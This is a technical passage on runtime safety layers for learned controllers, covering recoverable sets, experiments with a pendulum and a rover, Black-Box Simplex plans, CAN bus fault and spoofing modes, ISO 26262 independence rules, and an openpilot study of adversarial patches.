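Testing the predicted state closes this gap. If the machine is in the recoverable set and the proposed command keeps it there, the command is harmless for this cycle. If the command would take it out of the set, the safety layer rejects the command before the actuator carries it out, and the backup controller starts from the current state, which is still recoverable. The same reasoning applies in every later cycle, provided that the prediction is accurate and the backup controller works as designed. In the braking example, allowing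 10 milliseconds for the next check serves the same purpose, because it moves the trigger 20 centimetres further from the obstacle.

A safety layer must check more than whether the next state will be free of collisions. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that machines have inertia, so once they reach that state it may be too late to correct anything. If the cycle were short enough, the car two feet from the wall would pass a check of the next state alone.

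### A pendulum and its safety layer on one chip

Nesti and colleagues put a learned controller and its safety layer on a single chip and used them to balance a real pendulum. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divides the chip into two isolated domains. The neural network runs under Linux in one domain, on three processor cores. The safety layer and the backup controller run under a real-time operating system in the other, on one core. Only the second domain can access the sensors and the motor, so every learned command has to pass through it.

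The safety layer's check runs every 2 milliseconds, and the control program, which sends a command to the motor, runs every 4. The pendulum's state *x* consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. From these, the safety layer calculates an instability index:

*V* = *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*

The index *V* is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and it grows as the pendulum moves away from that state. The researchers chose the matrix *P* so that the states with *V* below 1 form the largest ellipsoid they could fit into the recoverable set. When *V* reaches 1, the backup controller takes over. This controller is a simple formula that sets the motor voltage in proportion to the deviations from the upright position.

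In one test, a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the neural network made the disturbance worse. The safety layer switched to the backup controller, which returned the pendulum to nearly upright before the network resumed control.

This check tests the current state, not the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and because the ellipsoid is considerably smaller than the true recoverable set, so the pendulum should still be recoverable shortly after leaving the ellipsoid. To test the ellipsoid, they sampled states on its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup controller recovered from every one. The pendulum also remained recoverable throughout their experiments.

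That is reasonable evidence for this pendulum, but the design now relies on a buffer of unknown size. A machine with a longer control cycle or a stronger motor could cross such a buffer within one cycle, so its designers couldn't use the same evidence to justify leaving out the prediction.

### Late and outdated commands

A learned command may be right for the state the network calculated it from but wrong by the time it reaches the actuator. At 20 m/s, a command based on data 100 milliseconds old was calculated for a position 2 metres back. The safety layer therefore has to check a command's age as well as its effect.

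The pendulum's network writes each command to a memory slot that holds only the newest one. The safety layer checks whether a fresh command has arrived. If none has, the Linux side has missed its deadline, which the safety layer treats as a reason to switch, just like a high instability index.

The slowest measured pass through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond deadline. If a pass missed the deadline, the freshness check would switch the motor to the backup controller for a period instead of letting it keep following an old command. The learned controller's timing can therefore be unpredictable, as long as the safety layer's timing is predictable.

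### Testing the trigger distances on a rover

Nesti and colleagues used three zones around their rover instead of calculating a recoverable set. They found the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth corridor floor. To test the zones ahead of the rover, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of about 3 m/s and let the rover drive towards a wall. The limits slowed it in stages, and it stopped before the wall. At about 3 m/s, the rover travels 30 centimetres between two LiDAR scans, so the zones must allow for that distance as well as the braking distance.

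The network can normally request at most 1 m/s, which is also the stricter of the two speed limits. Ordinary runs therefore tested neither limit, so the researchers created two emergencies.

In the first test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The safety layer triggered a stop within the 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle. In the second, a simulated attacker doubled the network's output, so it could request up to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave along the corridor, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The safety layer reduced the speed in both bends and on part of the straight section, and the rover reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

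The zones at the sides have less margin than the one ahead. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The researchers justified the smaller zones by the network's speed limit of 1 m/s, which the simulated attack removed. The rover still got through, but this result gives little indication of how often it would.

### When the learned controller may drive again

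The simplest rule returns control to the learned controller as soon as the machine is back inside the recoverable set. This can cause rapid switching, known as chatter. The learned controller pushes the machine over the boundary, the backup controller brings it just inside, and the learned controller pushes it out again. According to Hobbs and colleagues, chatter can wear out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant.

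Using a stricter threshold for returning control, which is called hysteresis, prevents this. For the pendulum, the backup controller takes over when the index *V* reaches 1 and does not return control until *V* falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum must come back to within about 32% of the distance from upright to the boundary, whichever direction it came from. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by trial.

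Other designs use a separate condition for returning control. Auto GCAS returns it once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, and the rover stays stopped until a person acknowledges the stop.

The safety layer must take control quickly, but it can return control slowly because the backup controller keeps the machine safe in the meantime. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) use this difference in *Dynamic Simplex*. Before their system returns control to a learned driving model, it simulates 500 possible continuations with changing weather, traffic and sensor faults. It also penalizes frequent switching and does not return control at intersections, during lane changes or on roundabouts.

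The researchers tested the system in the CARLA driving simulator against a version that considered only the next step. With working sensors, the planning version returned control less often on all four tracks for which they give results. On one track, it averaged 2.4 returns per run, compared with 4.5 for the one-step version. When one camera was permanently blocked, the planning version returned control more often on two of the four tracks.

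Their switch towards safety is less suitable to copy. A neural network trained on 111,800 simulated drives estimates the risk of a collision, and the system weighs this risk against speed. The decision to intervene therefore depends on another learned component, which needs verification too, although Luo and colleagues assume that a real application would add conditions from a safety proof. They used CARLA's built-in autopilot as the safe controller, and it failed to complete some runs.

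### A stored plan for when the check runs late

So far, the safety layer's own check has always finished on time. A short formula makes this likely, but a simulation of the whole backup manoeuvre may take too long in a complicated situation. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues allows for this by always keeping a complete plan that has already passed the check. It works as follows:

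1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should lead to a state in which the machine can remain safely, such as standing at the side of the road.
3. A decision module simulates the whole sequence and checks it.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one and sends its first command to the actuator.
5. If the sequence fails, or the check does not finish in time, the module keeps the old sequence and sends the next command from that.

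Suppose a car's stored plan is to drive on for one cycle and then brake to a standstill. If the next check is late, the car starts to brake. If the following check finishes on time and approves a new plan, the car drives on. The late check slows the car a little, but the car always has a plan that leads to safety.

The machine provably stays safe because it starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces a plan only with another one that it has checked. The rest of a safe plan is also safe, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. Unlike in the original Simplex architecture, the backup controller needs no verification, because the module checks each of its plans. It can even be another neural network. Mehmood and colleagues contrast this with a neural variant of Simplex that retrains the learned controller during operation but still needs a verified backup.

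In one of two simulations of the design, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected ten proposed sequences and used stored commands instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the permitted minimum was 1.7.

In the other, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle from different directions. The backup controller consisted of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers had mostly analysed with two aircraft. With three aircraft and no decision module, two of them came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. With the module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet, 15 centimetres above the requirement.

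Such a narrow margin is acceptable only if the model is exact. The decision module can allow for uncertainty by calculating all the positions that the machines might reach. For seven robots, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, well within their 300-millisecond cycle. But stored commands do not respond to new measurements, so the range of possible positions grows with every step. The proof also covers only the disturbances that the engineers modeled, so a checked plan for the rover would not account for a box that someone throws in its way a moment later.

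### Recoverable sets that depend on the path ahead

A recoverable set that must hold in every situation is small. For example, a delivery robot might have to stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a pavement. If it has drifted to the left, it may be able to recover before a left-hand bend but not before a right-hand one. A set valid for all bends must exclude that position, even on days when the robot only turns left.

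Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) present a way around this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They divide the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges and calculate a recoverable set *R*<sub>k</sub> for each range *k* in advance. This took about 100 minutes for each backup controller on a laptop. While the robot is driving, the safety layer estimates which curvatures it will meet during the longest possible recovery, and uses only the states that are recoverable for all of these:

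*R*<sub>now</sub> = ∩ *R*<sub>k</sub>, for all ranges *k* on the path ahead

Fewer ranges mean fewer restrictions, so *R*<sub>now</sub> is at least as large as the set for all curvatures, but the estimate of the path has to be right. The safety layer calculates the curvature from neighbouring points on the path. If it averages over many points, it can underestimate a sharp bend and allow a state that isn't recoverable. If it uses few points, noise causes unnecessary interventions.

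The robot also has two backup controllers. The slower one drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the faster one drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The safety layer can start a recovery with the slower one and switch to the faster one partway through.

To test the design, the researchers repeatedly made the main controller steer the wrong way. They began with four sets of 1,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved exactly as the model predicted. The safety layer looked one 50-millisecond control cycle ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path. With both backup controllers available, the robot drifted 0.44 metres on average before the safety layer intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one or the other.

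The same look-ahead failed badly on the real robot and in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in all the tests on circular paths. The last column adds up the results for the real robot.

| Look-ahead | Realistic simulation | Real robot | Interventions in which the real robot left the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
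| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

The model assumes that the robot reaches a new speed and turning rate instantly, but a real robot takes time to do so and its wheels slip. Using this model with a one-cycle look-ahead is much like setting the car's trigger at 28.6 metres. A longer look-ahead makes the safety layer intervene sooner, which compensates for what the model leaves out. The researchers found the necessary length by testing, not by proof. Ten cycles were enough in the realistic simulation but not quite enough on the real robot. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the calculation.

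The threshold for returning control mattered much less than the look-ahead. In the realistic simulation, the researchers tried returning control at 80, 90 and 100% of the limit they had calculated for it, and the choice had no systematic effect. That limit lies well inside the recoverable set, so even the 100% setting leaves a gap between the two switching points.

The safety layer took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision over 81,749 decisions on the real robot. The slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times the average but less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond cycle. The researchers cannot yet explain the difference and call for a proper timing analysis.

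In the final test, a neural network trained on recordings of a person steering the robot drove it around an urban test track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The safety layer intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path triggered it. The look-ahead was 12 cycles, between the 10 that had sometimes failed on the circular paths and the 15 that had always been enough.

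## Which faults defeat the priority?

A safety layer that acts in time still needs its sensors, processor and bus to work and the brake unit to receive its request. CAN tolerates many faults in this chain, but some keep a brake request from reaching the brake even though it has the lowest identifier on the bus. In one such case, CAN's own protective rules disconnect the safety unit.

### Interference on the wires

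Electrical noise can make a node read a 0 where another node sent a 1, or the reverse. The bit error rate is the share of bits that arrive wrong. In *Controller Area Network*, Ferreira and Fonseca report measurements of this rate from a university laboratory, an industrial production line and near a high-frequency arc-welding machine. Earlier researchers had to assume values. In *Fault-Tolerant Broadcasts in CAN* (1998), Rufino, Veríssimo and colleagues used one wrong bit in a million for benign environments and one in 10,000 for aggressive ones.

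A fully loaded 500 kbit/s bus carries 1.8 billion bits an hour, which gives the following numbers of errors.

| Environment | Bit error rate | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, measured | 3.0 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.054 |
| Production line, measured | 3.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 5.6 |
| Near arc welding, measured | 2.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 468 |
| Benign, assumed | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,800 |
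| Aggressive, assumed | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 180,000 |

Even the assumed benign rate is almost four times the rate near the welding machine. At the benign rate, an error occurs every two seconds on average and delays the brake request by at most 0.332 milliseconds, so scattered errors hardly matter. Repeated errors at the same sender, for example from a damaged connector, are more dangerous because CAN eventually disconnects that sender.

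### How CAN disconnects a failing sender

Every CAN node counts its own transmission errors. Under the rules that Bosch published in 1991, a failed transmission normally adds 8 to the count and a successful one subtracts 1. The count has two thresholds:

- At 128, after 16 failures in a row, the node becomes error-passive. It can still send, but after each transmission it must wait for 8 extra bits before it starts another.
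- At 256, after 32 failures in a row, the node goes bus-off, which means that it disconnects itself and no longer influences the bus.

The 8-bit wait lasts only 16 microseconds at 500 kbit/s, but other nodes can start transmitting during it. Suppose the safety unit's brake request has just failed for the 16th time and a door module has a status message ready. The door module starts as soon as the normal pause ends, while the safety unit is still waiting. The safety unit therefore misses the arbitration that its lower identifier would have won, and it has to receive the whole door message before it can compete again.

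A failed attempt to send a full 8-byte frame takes up to 166 bits, including the error signal. At 500 kbit/s, 32 failed attempts take up to 10.6 milliseconds, and the extra waits bring the total to about 11 milliseconds. If another node uses each of those waits to send a full frame, the safety unit goes bus-off after about 15 milliseconds.

Disconnecting a faulty node protects the others, but if that node is the safety unit, the car loses its override. The node may return once it has read 128 runs of eleven 1s. This takes 2.8 milliseconds on an idle bus but may take 34.6 milliseconds on a full one, where each frame contains only one such run, at its end. According to Ferreira and Fonseca, the node also needs a hardware or software reset, so a safety unit stays disconnected if its programmers forgot this step.

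Ordinary noise is unlikely to push a healthy node this far. Because a failure adds 8 and a success subtracts 1, the count rises in the long run only if more than one transmission in nine fails. For a 135-bit frame, this requires about 9 wrong bits in 10,000, more than 3,000 times the error rate near the welding machine. A bad cable, a faulty line driver or a short burst of strong interference is a more likely cause.

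Most CAN controllers can warn their software when the error count reaches 96, which takes 12 failures in a row. The warning gives the safety unit time to react, but the unit needs another route to the brake, such as a second bus or a separate wire. Either adds cost and connections that can fail.

### A node that keeps sending

The error count catches only senders whose frames fail. If a programming error makes a computer send valid frames far too often, its count stays at zero, so it never goes bus-off. Ferreira and Fonseca consider this more serious than a faulty CAN controller that sends at random times, because the faulty controller eventually disconnects itself.

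The effect of such a babbling node depends on its identifiers. If the learned controller's computer floods the bus with frames that rank below the brake request, the request still waits for at most one of them, or 0.27 milliseconds. But the flood also blocks every message that ranks below it, possibly including the wheel speeds that the safety layer needs to recognise the danger. If the flood has a lower identifier than the brake request, and so a higher priority, the brake request never gets through.

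Hardware faults can also cause babbling. In *Overcoming Babbling-Idiot Failures in the FlexCAN Architecture*, Buja, Zuccollo and Pimentel give the example of a short circuit that holds the wires at 0. No node can then send a message, whatever its identifier.

A node with a faulty receiver can also destroy other nodes' frames by signalling errors that don't exist. CAN limits the damage by raising the faulty node's error count faster than the sender's. Suppose a node wrongly detects an error in every frame from the safety unit, and both start with a count of zero. Each destroyed frame adds 9 to the faulty node's count (1 for the error and 8 because the other nodes' error signals outlast its own) and 8 to the safety unit's. After 15 frames, the faulty node reaches 135 and becomes error-passive, so it can no longer destroy frames, and the brake request arrives about 5 milliseconds late. By then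 the safety unit's count is 120, one failure short of the same state.

### Bus guardians

A bus guardian is a separate device that can stop a node from sending. Broster and Burns, in *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems*, compare three ways to connect one:

- The guardian is a node of its own that reads the bus and can shut down the faulty node over a direct wire. The guarded node needs few changes, but the guardian reacts only after a wrong message has gone out.
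- The guardian switches the node's line driver on and off. The node requests permission for each message, so a wrong message reaches the bus only if the guardian makes a mistake too.
- The guardian sits between the node and the bus and handles all the node's traffic. It has to implement the CAN protocol itself and be highly reliable, because it is the node's only connection.

It is hard for a guardian to recognise a wrong message on CAN because nodes may send at any time. For a message that should appear every *T* milliseconds, Broster and Burns estimate when the sender's program produced the previous one, *S*<sub>i−1</sub>. In the simplest version of their test, the guardian treats the next message as too early if it appears on the bus at a time *N*<sub>i</sub> with

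*N*<sub>i</sub> < *S*<sub>i−1</sub> + *T*

A message can wait up to *Q* milliseconds for the bus, so the estimate can be off by that much. If a message has a period of 10 milliseconds and can wait up to 2, the guardian may accept one up to 2 milliseconds early. Engineers can treat this inaccuracy as additional jitter in the response-time calculation. Broster and Burns (2003) found in *An Analysable Bus-Guardian for Event-Triggered Communication* that the extra delay on CAN was small enough for practical use.

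Buja and colleagues built a much simpler guardian that has its own clock and power supply and doesn't need to implement the CAN protocol. It gives the node a short period to transmit only if enough time has passed since the last such period. Outside that period, a logic gate turns every bit from the node into a 1, which cannot override anything on the bus. This guardian limits how often the node sends but not what it sends, so the node can still send a wrong command or use a wrong identifier during its permitted time.

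A guardian can also fail and silence a healthy node. It is therefore safer to put one on the learned controller's computer, because a failure there would disable automated driving, while a failure on the safety unit would block the brake request. openpilot puts its panda board in the same place.

### Replacing the bus or adding a timetable

Designers can guard against hardware faults by replacing the single shared cable. *Management of Media Replication in ReCANcentrate* (Barranco, Proenza and Almeida, 2008) describes a design that connects every node to two hubs by separate cables. Each hub combines the signals from all working nodes and cuts off any node that is stuck at one value or sends random bits. The design uses ordinary CAN components, but each node needs two CAN controllers, four line drivers and two sets of cables. The hubs did not yet isolate a node that sends valid frames too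 often, but this improvement was planned.

Another option is to send messages on a timetable. Time-Triggered CAN (TTCAN), an extension of the standard, reserves some time windows for a single message each and leaves others open to normal arbitration. A guardian can then block a node outside its windows without estimating anything. But an urgent request has to wait for its window. If the window comes once every 10 milliseconds, a request that has just missed it waits almost 10 milliseconds, compared with 0.27 milliseconds on ordinary CAN.

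TTCAN's timetable protects better against babbling nodes than against noise. TTCAN doesn't resend a damaged frame in a reserved window. This stops one node's errors from delaying another node's messages, but the damaged message is lost unless the sender transmits it again in a later window. Broster, Burns and Rodríguez-Navas (2005), in *Timing Analysis of Real-Time Communication Under Electromagnetic Interference*, found that ordinary CAN may generally be more likely than TTCAN to deliver messages on time under random interference.

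### When only some nodes accept a command

Some cars have a separate brake or motor unit at each wheel. If only the left units accept a brake request, the car pulls to the left. CAN normally prevents this, because any node that detects an error destroys the frame for all the others. But in 1998, Rufino and colleagues described a gap in this protection at the very end of the frame.

A receiver accepts a frame if it has detected no error by the last bit but one. The sender waits for one more bit before it considers the frame sent. The gap opens in four steps:

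1. Interference changes the last bit but one at the left-hand units only. They reject the frame.
2. They signal the error during the last bit. The right-hand units have already accepted the frame and keep it.
3. The sender detects the error signal and prepares to resend the frame.
4. If the sender works, every unit receives the second copy and the right-hand units have the command twice. If the sender fails before it can resend, the left-hand units never get the command.

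A duplicated message does no harm if the command is "brake at 5 m/s<sup>2</sup>", but if the command is "brake 1 m/s<sup>2</sup> harder", the receiver applies the increase twice. Designers should therefore send absolute values or number their messages so that receivers can discard copies.

A lost command requires two events in quick succession. Rufino and colleagues calculate the probability for each frame as

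*p* = (1 − *b*)<sup>*L*−2</sup> × *b* × (1 − e<sup>−*λ*Δ*t*</sup>)

Here *b* is the bit error rate, *L* is the frame length in bits, *λ* is the rate at which nodes fail, and Δ*t* is the time until the sender has resent the frame. The researchers assumed a 1 Mbit/s bus with 32 nodes, a 90% load, 110-bit frames and a Δ*t* of 5 milliseconds. Depending on the error and failure rates, they got between 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> such losses per hour. All these values exceed 10<sup>−9</sup>, the aerospace industry's limit for dangerous failures.

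Later authors disagreed about how much this matters. Ferreira and Fonseca repeated the calculation with the measured bit error rates and got about 10<sup>−13</sup> losses per hour for the laboratory, 10<sup>−11</sup> for the production line and 1.05 × 10<sup>−9</sup> near the welding machine. They concluded that ordinary CAN stays below the limit, although the last value is slightly above it. For TTCAN, which doesn't resend the frame, they calculated 7.59 losses per hour near the welding machine. Barranco and colleagues call the probability of these cases controversial and leave the cases out of their design.

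Contrary to Rufino and colleagues, Tindell (2020) states in *CAN, atomic broadcast and Buridan's Ass* that CAN always delivers a frame to every node on the bus, with duplicates and disconnected nodes as the main exceptions. But he doesn't discuss a sender that fails between the two attempts to send a frame.

The measured error rates support the lower estimates, but the formula multiplies the probability of interference by the probability of the sender's failure, which is valid only if the two are independent. A collapsing power supply could cause both at once, and the formula would then give a result that is far too low.

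Error-passive receivers are a simpler cause of lost commands. A receiver in this state cannot destroy a frame, so if it alone detects an error, the sender does not resend the command and the receiver loses it. Some researchers therefore recommend switching a node off when its error count reaches 96. Every node still on the bus can then force a resend, but a safety unit disconnects after 12 failures in a row instead of 32.

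### Commands from a false sender

CAN cannot verify who sent a message, and any node can send any identifier. *CAN protocol vulnerabilities* (2012) calls this a limitation in scope more than a design defect, because CAN's developers did not intend it to be secure. A faulty or compromised computer on the same bus could therefore send messages with the safety unit's identifier.

Message authentication lets the brake unit reject forged messages. The safety unit and the brake unit share a secret key. The safety unit calculates a short code from the key, the message and a counter, and sends the code with the message. The brake unit repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the code is wrong. The counter prevents a recorded message from working a second time.

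In classical CAN, a 3-byte authentication code and a 1-byte counter leave only 4 of the 8 data bytes for the command. CAN FD leaves more room because its messages can carry up to 64 data bytes. A random 3-byte code is correct about once in 16.8 million attempts. Calculating and checking the code adds to the response time. After a restart, the safety unit must also recover the right counter value before the brake unit will accept its messages.

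Receivers can authenticate a message only after it arrives, so authentication cannot stop a false sender from winning arbitration or flooding the bus. It also does not help if the learned controller's computer has the safety unit's key.

Designers can also put the driving computer on a separate bus and connect it to the brakes through a gateway, which forwards only certain identifiers and only at a limited rate. The safety unit sits on the brake side. A flood from the driving computer stays on its own bus, and the gateway blocks false safety messages. Forwarding adds at least one more frame time to each learned command, and a failed gateway cuts off automated driving. The gateway also forwards harmful commands that arrive under a permitted identifier, so the safety layer still has to check the commands.

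### When the safety layer goes silent

All the remedies so far help the safety unit's message get through, but a unit that has lost power cannot send one. On a CAN bus, a dead node drops out of arbitration and the next most urgent message wins. If the safety layer relies on an override message, the learned controller then continues without supervision, and nothing on the bus indicates a fault.

With a renewed permission, the safety unit instead sends a regular message allowing the learned controller to drive, and the brake unit stops the car if that message does not arrive in time.

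| Situation | Override message | Renewed permission |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | car drives on | car drives on |
| Safety unit detects danger | safety unit sends a brake request | safety unit stops sending permission |
| Safety unit loses power or goes bus-off | car drives on unsupervised | car stops |
| Cable to the safety unit breaks | car drives on unsupervised | car stops |
| Safety program hangs, but its CAN controller repeats the last message | depends on the last message | car drives on unless the brake unit checks a counter |

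The other nodes cannot rely on error signals to tell them that a broken cable has cut off the safety unit. If the break leaves the safety unit alone on its piece of cable, no node acknowledges its frames, so it keeps repeating them. Under Bosch's rules, the missing acknowledgments make it error-passive but never bus-off. Meanwhile, the rest of the bus works without errors. Tindell recommends that each node regularly send a heartbeat, a message that tells the others it is still connected. A permission is a heartbeat too, and the actuator acts when the permission stops arriving.

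Suppose the safety unit renews its permission every 10 milliseconds and the brake unit stops the car if none arrives for 30 milliseconds. At 72 km/h, the car can travel 60 centimetres before the brake unit reacts. An explicit brake request crosses the bus in 0.54 milliseconds if there are no errors. It makes sense to use both, so that a request stops the car when the safety unit detects danger and a missing permission stops it when the safety unit fails.

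The permission works only if the brake unit itself measures the time. The safety program should renew the permission only after completing a check, because an automatic timer could keep sending permissions after the program has crashed. A new counter value in each message guards against a CAN controller that repeats an old message.

The timeout must be long enough to tolerate ordinary delays. With a 30-millisecond timeout, a single transmission error does not matter, but a safety unit that has gone bus-off may need 34.6 milliseconds to return on a full bus, so the car would start to brake.

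The main disadvantage is that every failure of the safety unit now stops the car. The lower of the two failure rates that Rufino and colleagues assumed is one in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would have about one such stop per day. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too, and a car stopping in a bend still needs steering. The brake and steering units therefore need a stored plan for a controlled stop, or the car needs a second safety unit that can take over.

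The lock in the *twist_mux* selector can already work this way. openpilot's controls_allowed is also a permission, but the driver sets it, not a safety unit.

### Faults that hit both systems at once

A safety layer and a learned controller protect against each other's failures only if they do not usually fail together. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, that chance rises to about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from shared causes, so reducing the independent failures of either system helps very little.

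On the rover that Nesti and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier, the neural network and the safety program used the same three distances from one LiDAR. If the laser passed through a glass door, both would receive the distance to the wall behind it, and the safety program would never send its command, despite that command's absolute priority. A second kind of sensor, such as radar or ultrasound, would help detect the door, but it costs money and produces false alarms too.

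On the pendulum system, the hypervisor protected the safety layer from a crash in Linux, but a failure of the shared chip, its power supply or the hypervisor could still stop both Linux and the safety layer.

Broster and Burns list similar risks for a guardian and its node: the clock, the processor, the operating system, shared data and a mistake in the protocol. Some are hard to remove. Separate clocks prevent one fast clock from giving both devices the wrong time, but they drift apart, so the designers have to synchronise them, which creates a new connection between the devices.

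One system can also disturb the other without sharing any parts, as Uber's and Volvo's radars could in the Tempe car.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes cascading failures, where one part's failure causes another part to fail, from common-cause failures, where a single event makes both fail directly. Freedom from interference means that there are no cascading failures between parts that could violate a safety requirement. Independence also excludes common-cause failures that could do so.

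For software, the standard groups possible interference under timing, memory and the exchange of information. A learned controller could use up the processor time that the safety layer needs, overwrite its memory, or disrupt its messages. The standard's examples of message faults include loss, delay, repetition, a false sender, delivery to only some receivers and a blocked channel, and cover most of the CAN faults above.

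Under ISO 26262, engineers can develop a learned controller less rigorously if it is sufficiently independent of the safety layer. They can divide a requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level, between the two. In one permitted division, the safety layer carries the full ASIL D requirement and the controller needs only ordinary quality management. If the two share a sensor, a power supply or a processor, the engineers must show that a fault in the shared part cannot defeat both, or develop that part to ASIL D as well.

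The independence requirement also applies to learned controllers. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has no special methods for trained networks, but ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on requirements, training data and testing for AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera cannot see through fog.

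Fog can make both systems miss a pedestrian, even if they have separate processors, power supplies and software, because it blinds both sensors. Checking for faulty parts will not reveal this shared cause, so engineers also have to compare the conditions in which each system performs badly.

### Faults, effects and remedies

| Fault | Effect on the safety command | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
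| Scattered bit errors | up to 0.332 ms of delay per error | automatic resending | small loss of capacity |
| Repeated errors at the safety unit | loses its equal place after 16, goes bus-off after 32 | early warning and a second route to the brake | extra wiring |
| Flood of valid messages | no effect beyond one frame if the flood ranks lower, never arrives if it ranks higher | bus guardian, timetable or gateway | guardian can silence a healthy node, timetable delays urgent requests |
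| Wires stuck at 0 | never arrives | hubs with separate cables | duplicate controllers and cables |
| Only some units accept the command | uneven braking | absolute values, numbered messages, repetition | does not help if the sender has failed |
| False sender | a false message can replace or imitate it | authentication and a gateway | data space, computing time, key management |
| Safety unit dead or disconnected | no command | renewed permission with a timeout in the actuator | every failure stops the car |
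| Cause shared with the learned controller | missing or wrong | different sensors, separate power and processors | expense, more false alarms, weather can still affect both |

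## Should the safety layer always win?

A safety command that reaches the brake every time can still be the wrong command, and a fixed priority does nothing to prevent that.

### The case for a fixed rule, and against it

Engineers can predict what an unconditional priority will do, and they only have to show that the actuator obeys every command from the safety layer. Every exception adds work. Five yes/no conditions, such as "the aircraft is landing", give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations to check.

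A fixed rule also protects against a learned controller that is confident and wrong. If the safety layer yields whenever the network's confidence is high, it can let through the errors it is supposed to stop.

The argument against always letting the safety layer win is that a simple component has little information. The rover's safety program receives three distances, so it can't tell a concrete wall from a curtain. If it always wins, the rover follows it even when the learned controller is right.

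How sure the safety layer should be before it brakes depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L*<sub>miss</sub> the harm from not braking for a real danger, and *L*<sub>false</sub> the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

*p* × *L*<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>false</sub>

which is the same as

*p* > *L*<sub>false</sub> / (*L*<sub>false</sub> + *L*<sub>miss</sub>)

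On an empty road, needless braking might do 1% of the harm of a missed danger, so the car should brake if the danger is more than about 1% likely. If a lorry close behind raises the harm of needless braking to 25% of that of a missed danger, the car should brake only if the danger is more than 20% likely. A safety layer that doesn't look behind the car has to use the same threshold in both situations.

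Real emergencies are also rare, so even a good detector can be wrong most times it acts. If a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres and its safety layer has a false alarm once every 20,000, five out of six interventions are needless.

### openpilot with automatic braking ranked highest

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a fixed ranking of three safety measures. They connected openpilot's control software to the driving simulator MetaDrive and added the following:

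- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. At 80 km/h it brakes at 90% of full force when that time falls below 5.9 seconds, and at full force below 2.3 seconds.
- A command check copies the logic of openpilot's panda board and blocks accelerations outside the range from −3.5 to +2 m/s<sup>2</sup>.
- A simulated driver reacts after 2.5 seconds. The driver brakes hard after a collision warning or when the car gets too close to the one ahead, and steers back to the middle of the lane when the car nears a lane line.

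AEB had the highest priority, the driver came next and the command check had the lowest.

The researchers then falsified the output of openpilot's neural network, imitating printed patterns that mislead its camera. Distance faults changed the perceived distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres. Curvature faults changed the network's planned path by 3%. Mixed faults combined the two. The researchers planned 120 runs for each fault type, repeating six traffic situations ten times from each of two starting distances. Every run with a fault ended in an accident when there was no safety measure. Without faults, openpilot had 12 accidents in 120 runs, ten of them when the car ahead braked to a stop.

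The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Active measures | Distance faults | Curvature faults | Mixed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command check | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| AEB with corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| All three, AEB with corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
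| All three, AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

The distance faults give the clearest result. AEB with its own sensor prevented every accident. When it used the same corrupted data as openpilot, it braked in only 19.17% of the runs and prevented an accident in exactly that share. In the other runs it sent no command, so its top priority had no effect.

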